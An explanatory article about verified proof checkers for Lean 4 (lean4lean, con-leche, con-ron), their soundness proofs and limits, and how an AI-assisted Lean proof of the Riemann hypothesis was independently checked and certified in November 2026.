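A correctly stated theorem still needs a checker that rejects false proofs. Even several checkers may not be enough, because for one of the summer's kernel bugs, Lean's kernel and nanoda had both accepted the same false proof. The developers therefore wanted a verified checker, which comes with a formal proof that it accepts no false statement. By mid-October 2026, Lean included two, con-leche and con-ron. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis, and con-leche checked them the same day.

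### lean4lean and the missing part of its proof

Mario Carneiro had been working towards a verified checker for years. His paper *Lean4Lean* presents the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official C++ kernel. He wrote the checker in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it in the same language. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

Carneiro's motive was that the kernel had become less reliable. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, but features added for Lean 4 introduced some. Carneiro doesn't think more care or more testing would have been enough, because these bugs tend to occur in cases that the developer never thought of.

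Verifying a checker requires an exact description of the rules it must follow. Carneiro's description has six kinds of expression and thirteen rules for deciding when two expressions are equal and what type they have. Under one rule, applying an "add 1" function to 5 gives the same result as 5 + 1. Under another, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. He then has to prove that the checker accepts only what the rules allow, and that the rules can't lead to a proof of False.

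The paper covers only part of this. Carneiro proved some basic facts about the rules and verified a few representative functions of the checker. This partial work exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

The largest gap concerned inductive types. One of the thirteen rules lets a checker use extra equations from a project's definitions, and Carneiro hadn't yet worked out exactly which equations a valid inductive definition may add. The Collatz bug was in this area, and lean4lean had it too. De Moura wrote in August that an attempt to finish this part of the proof would have revealed the bug. That is plausible, since the proof can't be completed while a necessary check is missing.

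In October, de Moura expected Carneiro to finish within a few months. In early December, Breitner mentioned a rumour that AI had completed the theoretical part, but that nobody had published it yet. The result would still be useful alongside the newer checkers, because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. It would show that the method behind the kernel's C++ code is sound, though it wouldn't prove anything about the code itself.

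### How con-leche began

Breitner started looking for a quicker route in July. He was on leave before the birth of his first child but kept working on Lean.

His first idea was a checker that would justify each step as it went, so that nobody would have to prove anything about the program as a whole. On 30 July, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it translated every Lean expression into a set. If the checker replaced 2 + 3 with 5, it would also have to prove that both expressions stood for the same set. If it concluded that 5 was a natural number, it would have to prove that the set for 5 belonged to the set of natural numbers. A small LCF-style system would check these proofs. By coincidence, Paulson published his defence of LCF-style systems the same day.

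After a few weeks the prototype could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. It had to carry long statements about sets through every step, and it had to repeat work that an ordinary checker can skip. For example, before simplifying "the function that adds 1, applied to 5", the prototype may already have proved that the whole expression stands for a number, but this doesn't prove that 5 is a permitted input for the function. So it had to work out the types again before each such step, purely to complete the justification. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

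He abandoned the prototype but kept one piece, which became lean-inductive-models. The tool rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version follows the right computation rules.

### What con-leche's proof establishes

Con-leche also interprets Lean expressions as sets, but it relies on a single proof that covers the whole program in advance rather than constructing a justification for every step. According to de Moura, Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

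The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that a checker has accepted so far. A model assigns a set to each expression in a way that makes everything in the environment true.

Con-leche can't accept an environment that contains a proof of False, because every environment it accepts has a model. In the usual model, a true proposition stands for a set with one element, a false proposition for the empty set, and a proof of a proposition for an element of its set. A proof of False would therefore have to be an element of the empty set, which has no elements.

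The same reasoning applies to axioms. The false Fermat proof depends on an axiom that makes an empty string equal to a non-empty one. This equality is false in every model, so if de Moura's description of the theorem is exact, con-leche must reject the axiom.

The protection adds no work while the checker runs, because the proof about con-leche is already complete. To check all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel. With eight threads running in parallel, it finishes in about 100 seconds.

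The proof also helps check changes to the official kernel. As Arthur Adjedj simplifies the kernel's rules, Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its proof. If a change introduces a flaw in the logic, he should be unable to repair the proof.

### Is the proof circular?

The proof that con-leche is sound is a Lean proof, and the official kernel checked it. People wanted a verified checker because that kernel had bugs, so this looks circular.

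Con-leche's dependence on the official kernel to check its correctness proof matters less than it seems to. For con-leche to accept a false theorem, con-leche must contain a mistake, the official kernel must have accepted an invalid proof that no such mistake exists, and the false theorem's proof must exploit that mistake. The summer's kernel bugs also needed carefully constructed input, which is unlikely to appear by accident in a proof about a checker. Since an AI wrote the correctness proof, rechecking it with nanoda, which doesn't depend on the official kernel, would still be sensible.

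A second kind of circularity remains however many checkers are used. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of logic capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Without extra assumptions, Lean therefore can't prove that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a contradiction. Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent.

The set theory is somewhat stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms. Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC stays consistent when one also assumes that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Roughly, each of Lean's universes needs a set large enough to contain everything in it. ZFC can't prove that such sets exist, but set theorists have worked with them for decades without finding a contradiction. Carneiro's result didn't apply directly to Lean 4, because of features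 such as nested types, but con-leche follows his model.

None of this would persuade someone who believes that Lean's logic is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that con-leche is sound. But that person can study the set-theoretic argument without using Lean. For everyone else, the proof replaces trust in thousands of program details with trust in a theory that mathematicians understand well.

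### Why there is a second version in Rust

The proof about con-leche covers its logical definitions, not the compiled code that runs. If con-leche relied on a function with a fault like the one Trail of Bits found, it could accept a false proof even though the theorem about con-leche was true. A memory fault in Lean's runtime could have the same effect.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and called the result con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool that turns Rust code into Lean functions, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The soundness proof for that algorithm thus also applies to con-ron, but con-ron doesn't need Lean's compiler or runtime.

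A fault in Lean's runtime might make con-leche accept a false proof, but con-ron should then reject it unless Rust's compiler or runtime has a matching fault. De Moura considers such a match very unlikely. Using Aeneas means trusting one more tool, because the theorem about con-ron is only useful if Aeneas translates the Rust code correctly.

Con-ron gives little protection against a mistake in con-leche's soundness proof, since both checkers depend on that proof. Nanoda gives more protection because it uses a different algorithm.

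Lean 4.35.0 made it much easier to run all these programs. Its new command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with leanchecker, which contains the official kernel without most of the software that normally surrounds it. The `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron, and the official kernel with stricter memory checks. A user still needs `lake comparator` to confirm that a stranger's theorem matches a separately written statement.

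De Moura warned that this approach wouldn't work for the largest projects. One already had over 50 million lines, and people were proposing libraries of more than a billion. He wanted a more compact export format and a way to recheck a project in stages.

### A proof that nobody had read

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for real numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

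ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2. The positions of these points determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution.

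Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and at first released only the Lean version. Unlike with Anthropic's Fermat proof, nobody outside the project had a written argument to read and judge.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a guide he began writing with several AI models. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen assumptions that it didn't prove. For the time being, anyone who believed the theorem had to rely on Lean.

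### Sutherland's checks on 20 November

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code to run extensive checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the results as of 22:05 UTC. The project consists of 175,187 modules, or separate Lean files.

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling every module with Lean 4.33.1 | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
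| Replaying every module through the official kernel | All accepted | Finished at about 18:17 |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Newest con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean on every module | All accepted | Finished at about 21:55 |
| con-leche and con-ron as included in Lean 4.36.0 | Declined to check | None given |
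| Official kernel on the exported proof | No verdict yet | Still running |

The project and its libraries contain 15 axioms, all from Lean's core. The main theorems use only the three standard ones. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. This rules out the simple trick of changing Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and then proving an easier theorem.

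Five modules initially failed in lean4lean because their long calculations exceeded its default step limit. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

The two verified checkers that came with Lean declined the proof because it used a kind of definition that they didn't support. The definition was of a reflexive type, in which a constructor takes a function that returns values of the type itself. An example is a tree in which each node has one branch for every natural number:

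```
inductive WideTree where
  | leaf : WideTree
  | node : (Nat → WideTree) → WideTree
```

The newer con-leche supports that type and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the proof. A verified checker should decline what it can't handle, but declining meant that people who used only the verified checkers in the latest version of Lean couldn't check the proof that day.

Con-leche used roughly a tenth of nanoda's processor time, assuming both kept all their threads busy. The official kernel can use only one thread, so it takes much longer on an export of this size.

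### Why the string bug doesn't weaken the result

Lean 4.33.1 still has the faulty string function that Trail of Bits exploited. But the exploit requires native evaluation, which adds an extra axiom to the proof, and Sutherland found no such axiom among those the main theorems depend on.

The function also had a memory fault, which hostile code could in principle have used to interfere with Lean while it was compiling the proof. This is one reason to recheck the exported file with other programs. Nanoda is written in Rust and never calls the faulty function. Con-leche depends on Lean's runtime, but Sutherland's instructions are to build it with version 4.36.0, which includes both fixes for the string function. If a corrupted copy of Lean had exported an invalid proof, these programs should have rejected it.

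The lean4lean result is weaker evidence on this point because Sutherland built that checker with Lean 4.33.1, and it read the compiled files instead of the export.

Version 4.33.1 also contained the fixes for all eight soundness bugs from the summer. An unknown kernel bug was still possible, but a false proof that exploited it would also have had to pass nanoda and con-leche.

### Which theorem did Lean check?

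The project has five main theorems. The first uses Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed before the proof. The statements of the other four come from the release, although they use Mathlib's definitions of the functions involved.

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the effect of removing one of these conditions. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 isn't 1/2.

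The exception for s = 1 covers a point where the zeta function has no value, but every function in Lean must return something for every input. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll's construction for Mathlib involves a division by zero at that point. Lean defines the result as 0, and the construction gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. If that value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a false counterexample to the hypothesis.

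Loeffler's first version of the Riemann hypothesis statement didn't exclude s = 1, which Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. Lean can prove that the exclusion makes no difference, because the value it assigns to the zeta function at s = 1 isn't 0. The episode is still reassuring because it shows that experts had looked closely at the statement before anyone had a proof to defend.

One of the release's own statements is the Riemann hypothesis again in slightly different notation, and Lean immediately accepts that the two versions are equivalent. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function in which a repeating pattern of numbers multiplies the terms, as in

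1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

Mathematicians use Dirichlet L-functions to study primes that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number, such as primes that are one more than a multiple of 4. The generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions is the claim that their zeros, apart from some known exceptions, have real part 1/2.

The exact conditions matter more here. Two of the statements consider only points whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If a real part of exactly 0 were also allowed, the statement would be false, because one of the L-functions has infinitely many zeros there. This function is the sum over odd numbers, 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, which equals (1 − 1/2ˢ)ζ(s). The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at infinitely many points with real part 0.

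One of these two statements covers only primitive patterns, which don't come from a shorter pattern. This removes most of the unwanted zeros, but some primitive L-functions, such as the one for the pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, are still zero at s = 0. So the statement also needs the strict condition.

### The community's certification

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published on 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. They also answered the four questions Buzzard had asked on Xena nine days earlier.

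The communities argued that the statement could be trusted because it came from Mathlib and because experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it. Dozens of people had compiled the project and obtained the same export file. Community members had also written a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and both comparator and con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside programmers had accepted the proof. The version of con-ron that accepted it was presumably newer than the one that had declined it the day before.

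The certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis, not the statements about L-functions. Rubinstein finished his own check the same day at the University of Waterloo. It covers all five theorems, and he explains why their Lean statements match the usual ones. He compiled the whole project, replayed it through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda, and found no errors.

Paulson had complained about the size of stored proofs, and the export for this one is 61.6 gigabytes before compression. But people could recheck it where no hostile code could interfere, using checkers such as Nanoda, written by people who had nothing to do with the proof. This was particularly valuable because Claude had helped to find the proof, written the checker con-leche and run many of the checks.

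The remaining assumption about set theory is also fairly mild in this case. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every positive whole number passes a certain numerical test. If the hypothesis were false, some number would fail the test, and a finite calculation could prove that it fails. If set theory also proved the hypothesis, it would then contradict itself. So if set theory is consistent and proves the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis is true.

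### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, and a more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

Rubinstein ran `lake comparator --paranoid` on the compact edition. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted it, including con-ron and the official kernel with stricter memory checks. His computers didn't allow comparator's sandbox, so he ran the check without it, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result.

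The shorter proof is a rewrite of the original, so it isn't as independent a check as a completely different argument would be. It still makes a hidden exploit less likely. For the shorter proof to contain one, either an exploit in the original 17 million lines survived a rewrite that made the proof more than 200 times shorter, or the people and AI systems rewriting it introduced a new one.

The two proofs state their theorems in exactly the same words but use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same in both, but some of the lower-level definitions they depend on had changed. He noted that nobody had formally checked whether the two versions were equivalent. Artificial Wasteland compiled its 32 small theorems about the statements with both versions, and all passed, including the ones about −2 and the value at 1.
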